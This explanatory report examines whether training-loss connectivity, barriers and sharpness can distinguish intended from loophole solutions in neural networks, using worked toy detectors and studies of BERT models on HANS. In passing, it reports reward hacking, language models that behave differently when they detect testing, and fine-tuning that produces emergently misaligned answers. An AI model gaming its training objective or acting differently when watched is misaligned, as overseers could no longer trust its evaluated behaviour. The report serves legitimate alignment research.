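# What training-loss connectivity can and cannot show about intended and loophole solutions

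## Low-loss paths, intended solutions and loophole solutions

Neural networks trained from different random starting weights end up with very different weights. Even so, a continuous path through the space of possible weights usually connects any two of them, with training loss staying low all along it. This property is called mode connectivity, and researchers first reported it for large image classifiers in 2018.

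The finding bears on AI safety because training data can usually be fit in more than one way. One network may fit the data by doing what its designers want, while another may score equally well by exploiting a regularity or a scoring flaw. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high training score in a way its designers did not want. The question is what we can infer about how the two networks will act on new inputs if a low-loss path connects them, and what we can infer if none does.

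### Parameters, loss and the low-loss region

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The list of all their values, $\theta$, is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the network's average error on its training data. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts at a random point and repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in a direction that lowers the error on a small random batch of examples.

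Suppose a cow detector has only two parameters, $w_s$ and $w_b$, and outputs $w_s s + w_b b$ for each photograph. The input $s$ is 1 if the photograph contains something cow-shaped and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 if the background is pasture and 0 otherwise. The correct output is 1 for a cow and 0 for anything else. If every training photograph of a cow has a pasture background and no other training photograph does, then $s = b$ throughout the training set, and the loss is zero exactly when $w_s + w_b = 1$. The solutions $(w_s, w_b)$ form a line that includes $(1, 0)$, which uses only shape, and $(0, 1)$, which uses only background. Training on more photographs of the same kind would not rule out any of them.

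In this toy case, there are extra solutions because the data is redundant. Real networks have extra solutions even without redundancy, because they have more parameters than training examples. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that with $n$ parameters and $d$ data points, where $n > d$, the best settings usually form a smooth surface of $n - d$ dimensions. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the theorem for squared error and smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit). In a network with several outputs, each output on each data point removes one dimension. A network with a million parameters and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, would therefore have 500,000 dimensions of perfect solutions, provided that it can fit the data at all. The theorem does not guarantee this, so the surface may be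 empty.

Training in practice stops short of zero loss, so the more useful object is the low-loss region. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, define it as the set of all parameter settings whose loss on a given dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is at or below a chosen threshold $c$:

$$\{\theta : L(\theta;\mathcal{D}) \le c\}$$

The region depends on both the data $\mathcal{D}$ and the threshold $c$. If $c is high enough, the region is the entire space, so any two points in it are connected.

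### Paths and barriers

A low-loss path between two networks is a continuous path in parameter space along which the loss stays low. The simplest candidate is the straight line $a\theta_1 + (1-a)\theta_2$, with $a$ running from 0 to 1. Each point on this line is a weighted average of the two networks' parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The endpoints fully determine the line, so testing it only requires measuring the loss at points along it.

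How much the loss rises on that line is the barrier. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sup_{a\in[0,1]}\Big(L\big(a\theta_1+(1-a)\theta_2\big)-\big[a\,L(\theta_1)+(1-a)\,L(\theta_2)\big]\Big)$$

where "sup" picks out the largest value over all $a$. Say the two networks have losses of 0.02 and 0.06, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.50. At $a = \tfrac12$ the weighted average of the end losses is 0.04, so the rise there is 0.46. Strictly this is only a lower limit, since some other $a$ might give more. But Entezari and colleagues found that in their experiments the midpoint value differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001, and they report the midpoint.

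An older version of the formula subtracts the plain mean of the two end losses at every $a$. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) used it for classification error, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses it for pairs of about equal loss. The two versions give different barriers when one network fits better than the other. If the loss falls steadily from 0.06 to 0.02 along the line, the weighted version gives a barrier of zero, while the plain-mean version gives 0.02 even though the loss never rises. This difference matters for any loophole that scores better in training than the intended behaviour, so the weighted version is the one to use here.

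Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero. The cutoff is a convention, and Frankle and colleagues accept any barrier below two percentage points of error. From here on, a basin means a set of solutions in which any two can be joined by a barrier-free straight line. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any valley around a minimum or for all the starting points from which training reaches that valley.

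Curved paths are a different matter, because someone has to find them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, give the standard recipe. Fix the two trained networks as endpoints and put a movable bend point $\theta_{12}$ between them. The path can be two straight segments that meet at the bend, or a smooth curve:

$$(1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta_{12} + t^2\theta_2, \qquad t \in [0,1]$$

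The procedure then picks a random $t$, computes the network's loss at that point on the path, and moves the bend slightly to lower it. It repeats these steps until the loss is low along the whole path. This trains the path much as one trains a network, with the endpoints held fixed.

A curved path therefore depends on the data used to find it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) states that a quadratic path found on one dataset need not keep the loss low on another. The path is also not unique. Garipov and colleagues ran their search twice between the same two networks, starting the bend at the same midpoint both times, and the two bends finished 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart.

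A low-loss path, if sampled densely enough, shows that two networks are connected on the data used, but failure to find one may only mean that the search was poor. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a different method, which moves a chain of intermediate networks down the loss surface at right angles to the chain. They warn that it can get stuck on a path with higher loss than necessary, so the rise in loss along the path it finds is an upper bound on how much the loss must rise. When two networks are called "disconnected", this nearly always means only that the loss rises along the straight line between them.

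### Permutation symmetry

Permutation symmetry complicates straight-line paths. A network's hidden units are the intermediate quantities it computes between input and output. Under this symmetry, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's parameters but not its function. The number of solutions multiplies quickly as a result, since a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings.

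*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a shallow network trained to reproduce a target with $n$ units. If the network also has $n$ units, there are exactly $n!$ best settings, each isolated from the rest. If it has more units than the target needs, there are infinitely many. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) adds that one extra unit per layer is enough to join the isolated settings into a single connected set of zero loss.

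Straight lines do not benefit in the same way. Averaging a network with a shuffled copy of itself mixes units that do unrelated jobs, and the result can be useless. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between randomly shuffled copies of one trained network looked similar to barriers between networks from separate training runs. A barrier measured without aligning the networks may therefore reflect only the order of their units. Researchers usually align the networks before measuring the barrier, for example by reordering one network's units so that their responses to a batch of inputs match the other's as closely as possible. Finding the best order exactly is computationally hard, so the available methods are approximate.

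### A short history

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues found bent paths between trained networks along which the training loss stayed almost flat. Before then, the common picture was that each trained network sat at the bottom of its own separate valley. That picture had sound evidence behind it. Garipov and colleagues found that halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing. The bent paths avoided this kind of barrier, and Draxler and colleagues conjectured that the region below a certain low loss threshold is one connected piece. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multi-dimensional volumes of low loss joining many networks at once. Yao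 and colleagues have now built low-loss paths between image generators and between models that match pictures to captions.

Frankle and colleagues later tested straight paths. They partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order. When they split the copies at the very start, test error on the line between them rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. This barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training (ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10) or the first 20% (the larger ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs). The ResNet-50 copies had to share more of their training before the barrier also disappeared on the training images. For Inception-v3, another large network, the barrier on the training images never disappeared within the range they examined.

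In 2021 Entezari and colleagues proposed that the loss barriers between independently trained networks come mostly from differences in the order of their units. They conjectured that, once a network is wide enough, the units of most solutions found by SGD can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They proved this only for a wide network with one hidden layer at random initialisation, but their experiments on more than 3,000 trained networks failed to refute it. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) then aligned independently trained ResNets and found no barrier between them, though barriers remained between thin networks. According to Kiss and colleagues, that result held for networks with a particular normalisation step and 16 to 32 times the usual width; later work extended it to other normalisation schemes and, using a wider class of symmetries than permutations, to transformers,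 the design behind today's language models.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence supports only the pairwise claim that any two networks can be connected by some reordering. For all the networks to share a basin, each needs a single ordering that works with all the others at the same time, and there is still little evidence for that.

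### Which solution is which

A parameter setting is an intended solution if it fits the training data by doing what the designers want and keeps doing so on other inputs. A loophole solution scores as well or better in training by following a rule the designers do not want. In the toy cow detector, $(1,0)$ is intended and $(0,1)$ is a loophole. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes the same failure in real image classifiers. A network that relies on the surroundings does well on fresh test images from the same source but fails on photographs of cows at home. Ordinary test accuracy cannot distinguish the two solutions because fresh images from the same source share the quirk that makes the loophole work.

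Distinguishing the intended solution from the loophole solution requires off-distribution inputs, which the training data rarely or never contain. A probe set is a collection of such inputs chosen so that the two solutions give different answers. For example, a cow on a beach has $s = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the intended toy detector answers 1 and the loophole detector answers 0. The loophole rate is the share of probe inputs on which a network behaves as the loophole solution would. If a network misses 30 of 100 beach cows, its loophole rate is 30%, assuming the background causes the misses rather than a general failure to recognize cows.

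Lubana and colleagues built image sets that can serve this purpose. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class, and then replaced the image underneath while leaving the box in place. If the box indicates "plane" and the picture now shows a cat, the network's answer shows whether it relies on the box or the picture. Removing the box is a weaker test, because a network that depends on the box then lacks the cue it needs and its answers could be anything.

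Probe sets also make it easier to separate the question of whether two networks behave differently from the question of which, if either, is the intended solution. Discussions of connectivity tend to conflate the two. Draxler and colleagues found that the images misclassified by any two of their ResNets or DenseNets overlapped by at most 70%. Those networks therefore behave differently, but the overlap doesn't show that any of them is a loophole solution. Two networks could also differ because each has found a different loophole, with one relying on the pasture and the other on the photographer's watermark.

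The barrier could at best help with the first question. Swapping $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in the formula doesn't change its value, so the barrier cannot show which of the two is the intended solution. Showing that requires a statement of what the designers want and inputs on which that statement distinguishes the two solutions.

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about what a path or barrier shows. On one view, the training loss contains no information about inputs outside the training data, so no path or barrier computed from it can settle how networks behave on those inputs. Lubana and colleagues come closest to the opposite view. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss line can join two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features of the input. Others would study the training process instead of the geometry, because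 they think the important question is which solutions training tends to reach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) holds that networks always learn the easiest one.

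## The case that training loss cannot see behaviour off the distribution

The view that paths and barriers cannot settle off-distribution behaviour starts from the formula for the training loss. Take $n$ training inputs $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ with correct outputs $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(n)}$, and let $f_\theta$ be the function that a network computes with parameters $\theta$. Then

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

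where $\ell$ is the error on a single example. The network's outputs on the $n$ training inputs enter this formula, and no other outputs do. Two networks that agree on all the training inputs have the same loss, whatever each of them does elsewhere.

Every statistic of the loss surface comes from the training loss $L$. The height of a path is the value of $L$ at each point along it, and a barrier's size comes from comparing some of those heights with the heights at the ends. Sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution, comes from the second derivatives of $L$. The volume of a low-loss region depends on $L$ and the threshold for counting a loss as low. Someone who knew $L$ at every point of parameter space could work out all of these without running a network on any input outside the training set.

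### Swapping the labels

A network with two inputs and four weights is enough to show what follows from this:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=ab\,x_1+cd\,x_2$$

It is a slightly richer cow detector. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the photograph contains something cow-shaped and −1 otherwise, and $x_2$ does the same for a pasture background. Each input now passes through two weights in a row, as it would in a network with a hidden layer. (With one weight per input, the solutions formed a straight line, so there could be no barriers between them.) In the training data the two inputs always agree, and the correct output is $x_1$. With squared error, the training loss is

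$$L=(ab+cd-1)^2$$

which is zero exactly when $ab+cd=1$. Writing the weights in the order $(a,b,c,d)$, the setting $(1,1,0,1)$ has zero loss and computes $x_1$. The setting $(0,1,1,1)$ also has zero loss and computes $x_2$.

Suppose two teams train on these photographs, one to find cows and the other to find pasture. Since shape and background agree in every photograph, both teams label every photograph the same way, so their training loss is the same at every setting of the weights. For the cow team, $(1,1,0,1)$ is the intended solution and $(0,1,1,1)$ is the loophole, while for the pasture team it is the other way round.

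Any low-loss path that one team finds has the same loss at every point for the other team. Barriers, sharpness values and volumes are also the same for both. A rule for identifying the intended solution from these statistics would therefore pick the same network for both teams, and for one team that network is the loophole.

This is an argument about identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence could ever single out one hypothesis among several. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the same kind of argument about safety tests for language models. If two hypotheses about a model predict the same results on a finite set of tests, no rule based on those results can tell them apart, even if the hypotheses differ on everything outside the tests. Santos-Grueiro is mainly concerned with models that behave differently when something in the input reveals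 that they are being tested. The same problem arises in the label swap, even though the four-weight network has no way to recognize a test.

One could object that the toy solutions are symmetric in a way that real ones are not. Exchanging $(a,b)$ with $(c,d)$ leaves $L$ unchanged and turns one solution into the other, so their statistics must match. In real photographs, pasture may be much easier to detect than the shape of a cow, and a network that relies on pasture might lie in a flatter or larger part of the low-loss region. We could then use the training loss to tell the two networks apart.

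That is true, but it doesn't show which solution the designers wanted. Both teams would measure the same flat region around the pasture network, even though only one team wanted that solution. Concluding that the flatter solution is the intended one requires a further premise, for instance that designers usually want the solution that is easier to learn. That premise may be reasonable for some tasks, but $L$ can't establish it.

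### Four pairs of solutions

Even if the label swap shows that barriers can't identify the intended solution, they might still show whether two solutions behave differently. The four-weight network is a useful check because every case can be worked out by hand. The probe input is $(1,-1)$, which represents a cow with no pasture behind it. On this input the network outputs $ab-cd$, which is 1 if the network computes $x_1$ and −1 if it computes $x_2$.

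Each point on the straight line between $(1,1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,1)$ has the form $(1-t,\,1,\,t,\,1)$, so $ab+cd=(1-t)+t=1$ and the training loss is zero along the whole line. The output on the probe input is $1-2t$, so it goes from 1 to −1 while the training loss stays at zero.

The same two functions have other implementations. The weights $(1,1,0,0)$ also compute $x_1$, and $(0,0,1,1)$ also compute $x_2$. On the line between them $ab+cd=(1-t)^2+t^2$, which falls to one half at the midpoint, so the loss there is 0.25. Both ends have zero loss, so this is the barrier. A curved path avoids it:

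$$\big(\sqrt{1-t},\,\sqrt{1-t},\,\sqrt{t},\,\sqrt{t}\big)$$

Here $ab=1-t$ and $cd=t$, so the loss stays at zero. Whether a barrier separates the cow detector from the pasture detector therefore depends on which weights implement them.

A barrier can also separate two weight settings that compute the same function. Both $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0,0)$ compute $x_1$, because the two minus signs cancel. Halfway between them, all four weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 1, four times the barrier between the two detectors that disagree. In contrast, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0,1)$ compute the same function and have no barrier between them, since changing $d$ has no effect while $c$ is zero.

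| Pair of solutions | Same function? | Barrier on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,1)$ | No | 0 |
| $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ | No | 0.25 |
| $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0,0)$ | Yes | 1 |
| $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0,1)$ | Yes | 0 |

So all four combinations occur, and no barrier height in this network proves that two solutions agree or that they differ.

Aligning the networks first would help with the pair that differs only in sign, but only if the alignment flips the signs of $a$ and $b$. The usual alignment by permutation would not help, because each input has a single hidden unit and there is nothing to reorder. Rescaling can also create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. The weights $(10,\,0.1,\,0,\,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$ both compute $x_1$, but the barrier between them is about 4.1. Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 raises it to about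 600.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, for networks in which scaling the input of the last hidden layer's activation function by some factor scales its output by a fixed power of that factor. For any given height, such a network has two zero-loss solutions in the same connected piece with a higher rise in loss on the straight line between them. Under one further condition, reordering the units of the last hidden layer doesn't remove this rise.

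The theorem depends on allowing very large weights, though. Zhao and colleagues also show that, for solutions related by this rescaling, bounding the weights limits the rise in loss. They suggest that barrier-free lines occur in practice partly because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions.

### What a path passes through

Curved paths hold a surprise of their own. The two copies of the cow detector, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0,0)$, have a zero-loss path between them:

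$$(\cos\varphi,\ \cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi,\ \sin\varphi),\qquad \varphi\in[0,\pi]$$

The loss is zero throughout because $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$. At the halfway point the weights are $(0,0,1,1)$, which is the pasture detector.

Every zero-loss path between these two identical cow detectors passes through a pure loophole solution. The weight $a$ must go from 1 to −1, so it is zero at some point. There, $ab=0$, so zero loss requires $cd=1$ and the network computes $x_2$. Checking the behaviour of the two ends would not reveal that solution.

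Counting the separate pieces of the solution set doesn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues count them for linear networks with $l$ layers of square weight matrices, trained on data of full rank (enough independent examples to fix the overall linear map). The zero-loss set has $2^{l-1}$ pieces, whatever the network's width, and every piece computes that same map. In a three-layer network with one weight per layer, adding a skip connection, a shortcut that carries a layer's input past it, can reduce the number of pieces from four to three, but all three still compute the same function.

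Some networks are so wide that their low-loss regions are always connected. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem by Nguyen for networks with piecewise linear activation functions and layers that narrow towards the output. With $N$ training examples, the region where the loss is below any given threshold is connected if the first hidden layer has more than $2N$ units, and Nguyen later lowered the requirement to $N+1$. This condition depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, so a network that meets it has a low-loss path between an intended and a loophole solution however the two behave. Finding such a path is therefore no evidence about their behaviour. The condition is demanding, however, because 50,000 training images require more than 50,000 units in the first hidden layer.

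### Sharpness

Sharpness has a longer history than connectivity as a proposed sign of good generalization. Many researchers have associated flat minima with networks that do well on new data and sharp minima with memorization. In the four-weight network, the largest curvature of the loss at a zero-loss solution is

$$2\,(a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2)$$

This gives a curvature of 4 for both the cow detector $(1,1,0,0)$ and the pasture detector $(0,0,1,1)$. The curvature is 6 for the other cow detector, $(1,1,0,1)$, and about 200 for $(10,\,0.1,\,0,\,0)$, which also computes the cow function. In this example, the cow and pasture detectors can have the same sharpness even though they are different functions, and sharpness varies by a factor of about 50 among parameter settings that all compute the cow function.

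Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made the same point about deep networks built from rectifier units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones. Because these networks have symmetries, one can construct an equivalent network at an arbitrarily sharper minimum. More recently, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalize perfectly. It proposes reading sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is, which may be useful to know but does not show whether the function is the intended one.

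Measuring curvature along a whole path gives more information. According to *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), curvature typically rises along a flat path away from a trained network, but the two teams would measure the same rise.

### What happens when the data separate the two solutions

For the two teams to get different losses, they need photographs on which they disagree. Suppose the cow team adds cows without pasture, $(1,-1)$, and pasture without cows, $(-1,1)$, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now independent and all four combinations are equally common. The correct output is still $x_1$. The average loss becomes

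$$L_{\text{new}}=(ab-1)^2+(cd)^2$$

and zero loss now requires both $ab=1$ and $cd=0$. The pasture detector $(0,1,1,1)$, which used to be perfect, has a loss of 2. Had the grassland team labelled the same new photographs, its loss would have penalized the cow detector instead.

The new solution set is smaller than the old one and is disconnected. The equation $ab=1$ describes a curve with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The equation $cd=0$ describes two crossing lines, which form one piece. The number of pieces in the combined set is the product of these counts, a standard fact that Zhao and colleagues also use, so it has two pieces. The cow detectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0,0)$ lie in different ones. Previously, a zero-loss path joined them through the pasture detector, but with the added photographs that part of the path no longer has zero loss.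 Raising the loss threshold slightly doesn't reconnect them, because any path from positive to negative $a$ must pass through $a=0$, where the new loss is at least 1.

A connected region can therefore contain a smaller region that is not connected. Even a proof that all solutions with low training loss form one connected set would not show whether the intended solutions in that set are connected to one another. Every path between two intended solutions might pass through solutions that do something else.

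On the line from $(1,1,0,1)$ to $(0,1,1,1)$, the new loss is $2t^2$. It rises from 0 to 2 but never exceeds $2t$, the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The barrier as defined here is therefore zero, even though the network at $t=1$ performs badly. A barrier of zero on a set of probe inputs means little without the losses at both ends.

Whether adding data always shrinks the low-loss region depends on how one sets the threshold. If the loss is a sum of non-negative per-example errors, a new example can never lower it, so no new parameter settings can enter the region. The same holds if every example must separately stay below the threshold, because each new example adds a condition.

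The claim fails when the loss is an average and the threshold is fixed. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the network has weights $(0.75,\,1,\,-0.25,\,1)$. On the original data $ab+cd=0.5$, so the loss is 0.25 and the network lies outside the region. The network gives exactly the right answers on $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so adding those inputs halves its average loss to 0.125 and brings it inside the region.

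In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) study why some small transformers trained on modular arithmetic start to generalize only long after they have fit their training data. They attribute the delay to a mismatch between the low-loss regions of the training data and the validation data. They argue that as the data grow, both regions shrink and align, and the delay disappears. They acknowledge that with an average loss the shrinking is a heuristic, not a theorem, because low errors on some examples can offset high errors on others. This problem does not arise at a loss threshold of exactly zero, because an average of non-negative errors is zero only if all of them are.

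### Underspecification

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. This concern predates the work on connectivity, and statisticians have used Breiman's name for it, the Rashomon effect, since 2001. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) brought the problem to deep learning. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. People tend to treat such predictors as interchangeable, which the paper identifies as a key reason systems fail after deployment.

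One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts, however many or precise, determine only this difference, just as the training photographs determine only $ab+cd$ for the cow detector. Suppose the early growth rate is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits, and so does a rate of 0.4 with five. But each infected person initially infects three others in the first case and two in the second, so if nothing stopped them, the first epidemic would reach about 94% of the population and the second about 80%.

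Its experiments show the same thing in large networks. ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, but their results diverged on stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. Several copies of the language model BERT did about equally well on MNLI, a benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another, but varied on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which superficial cues such as shared words give the wrong answer. The HANS result is more relevant here because the test was designed with a specific loophole in mind.

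Later work mostly makes this worry more precise. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions first become more alike, then diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones do not reconverge.

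This convergence is some evidence against assuming that scale makes underspecification worse, but it is uneven. Models agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Agreement is weakest where the models have seen the fewest examples, so these results give little reason to expect agreement on inputs they have hardly seen.

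Picking the best seed doesn't reliably solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that certified robustness, which is how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer, varies widely between seeds. For networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a seed that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. A network that does well on one test set may therefore have been lucky on those inputs, and a loophole rate measured on a single probe set may likewise not hold on another.

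Seed variance also makes it harder to compare methods. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had a more than 5% chance of falsely claiming to outperform an earlier model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to their calculation, which means that a claim of superiority needs more evidence.

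If ordinary test data can't distinguish two candidates, we need to test them on some other input. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that distinguishes two given candidates. For the cow and pasture detectors, one photograph of a cow on a beach would be enough. Real networks are harder to test because the tester doesn't have a list of the candidate rules.

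### Where the argument stops

The label swap shows that no statistic of the training loss can identify which solution is intended. It doesn't rule out a relationship between such statistics and whether two networks differ, because both teams would agree on whether the networks treat beach cows differently.

The four pairs of solutions bear on that question, but they rule out only a proof. Their weights were chosen by hand, and SGD might rarely produce pairs like $(1,1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,1)$, which behave differently with no barrier between them. If researchers also removed the barriers that come from sign flips, rescaling and reordering, a remaining barrier could be a fairly good sign that two solutions behave differently.

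How much one should expect from this depends on how far the same weights serve both kinds of input. At one extreme they don't at all. Add a fifth weight to the detector:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=ab\,x_1+cd\,x_2+e\,(x_1-x_2)$$

In the original training data $x_1-x_2$ is always zero, so $e$ has no effect on the loss anywhere. With the other weights at $(1,1,0,0)$, the network detects cows when $e=0$ and pasture when $e=-1$. These two versions have the same sharpness, and the loss is constant along the line between them. The gradient for $e$ is also zero, so SGD on this loss leaves $e$ at its initial value. In a network like this, the training loss carries no information about whether two solutions differ in $e$.

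The four-weight detector has no such spare weight. Fitting the training data constrains $ab$ and $cd$ together, and those same two products determine the answer on $(1,-1)$. Large networks are presumably somewhere between these two cases. A unit that responds to the outline of a cow on grass will often respond to the outline of a cow on sand, so changes that disrupt recognition in one setting may disrupt it in the other. This is a reason to look for a correlation between loss geometry and off-distribution behaviour, though it leaves the strength of the correlation unknown.

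In at least one setting, training loss did track behaviour off the training distribution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies an effect in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad examples makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, was trained on risky financial advice, lower training loss in most cases went with more misaligned answers to general questions. Changing the learning schedule did not lead to meaningfully different solutions. In that setup, one could therefore make a decent guess about off-distribution behaviour from the training loss, but the researchers learned the direction of the relation by asking the model the general questions. The loss curve for training on sound financial advice would look much the same, yet nobody would expect a lower loss there to go with more misaligned answers.

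Lubana and colleagues make a correlation claim of this sort when they say that barriers go with different mechanisms. They call a network invariant to a change in some attribute of the input if the change doesn't raise its loss, and they say two networks share a mechanism if they are invariant to the same changes. Testing this takes altered inputs, such as images with the cue moved at random, so they measure mechanism separately from the training-loss barrier. The two sign-flipped cow detectors don't refute the claim, because it allows for symmetries of the network. The label swap doesn't refute it either, since a network that relies on pasture does so no matter which team trained it.

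## The case that barriers reveal what a model has learned

On this view, if a barrier remains between two trained networks after their units are aligned, the networks have probably learned to use different features of the input. The claim applies to trained networks, not to hand-picked weights.

Testing this requires many trained networks, measurements of the barriers between them, and a separate check of how each network behaves on probe inputs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) combines all three for language models.

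### BERT models that differ only by seed

Each model started as a copy of BERT, which had already learned from a large body of text, plus a new output layer with random weights. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy, meaning that they continued its training on one specific task. Training runs on the same task differed only in the random seed, which determined the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers did not steer any copy towards a loophole.

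The main task was MNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark mentioned earlier. If the dog scared the cat, it follows that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A network that answers "follows" whenever the words overlap gets the first case right and the second wrong. The HANS stress test contains many pairs like the second case. In its lexical-overlap part, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first. In its constituent part, the second sentence is a complete grammatical piece of the first. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't imply "The dog barked".

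Juneja and colleagues ranked 100 MNLI models by their accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. They took the five best and the five worst, and measured the loss on 512 random examples at steps of one tenth along the straight lines between them. Models within each group were well connected, but the loss rose in the middle of the lines between the groups.

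This was unexpected, because earlier work had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected. Reordering the units probably wouldn't remove the barriers. When the researchers applied the alignment method from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head (a component of a transformer layer), the best match it found was the existing order, though it may have missed better ones.

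These plots use the loss on MNLI's validation set, which contains new examples from the same sources as the training data, rather than the training loss. An appendix repeats the analysis with the training loss, and the relation with HANS accuracy is again strong. So a statistic of the training loss correlated with behaviour on unusual inputs, which the label-swap argument did not rule out.

The barrier lies on the straight line between models, and curved paths can avoid it. Such paths were easy to find between a model that did well on HANS and one that did badly, and MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along them. HANS loss varied, and some networks on these paths did badly on lexical overlap. Juneja and colleagues conclude that SGD finds the better models even though they lie in a connected low-loss volume with many worse ones.

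### The convexity gap

To compare all 100 models, the researchers needed one number per pair. They found that the ordinary barrier misses some bumps, so they defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sup_{\gamma,\beta\in[0,1]}B\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\ \beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big)$$

Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on a straight line between two networks are 0.40, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40. The barrier between the ends is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.40. But between the second and fourth points the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.20, so the convexity gap is 0.10. This rise matters for whether both networks could move along the line to the same minimum without their loss increasing.

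Juneja and colleagues also use "basin" more strictly than this report does. They require every weighted average of any number of models in the basin to have a loss no more than a small amount $\epsilon$ above the same weighted average of the models' own losses. A set of models can fail this requirement even if the line between every pair is barrier-free. When the researchers plotted the loss on planes through three models, they saw a central bump even when all three came from the same group. The bump was largest when the plane mixed good and bad HANS models.

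The researchers then used spectral clustering, which places models with small convexity gaps near each other, to split the models into two groups. A model's position relative to the two group centres predicted its accuracy on lexical overlap fairly well. The correlation was larger than 0.65 in size with the convexity gap, but only 0.49 with the ordinary barrier. When the researchers halved the number of examples per measurement, the correlation with the convexity gap fell to 0.65.

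Sharpness was a much worse predictor, which counts against the simple explanation that models with poor HANS scores have higher barriers around them just because they sit in narrower minima.

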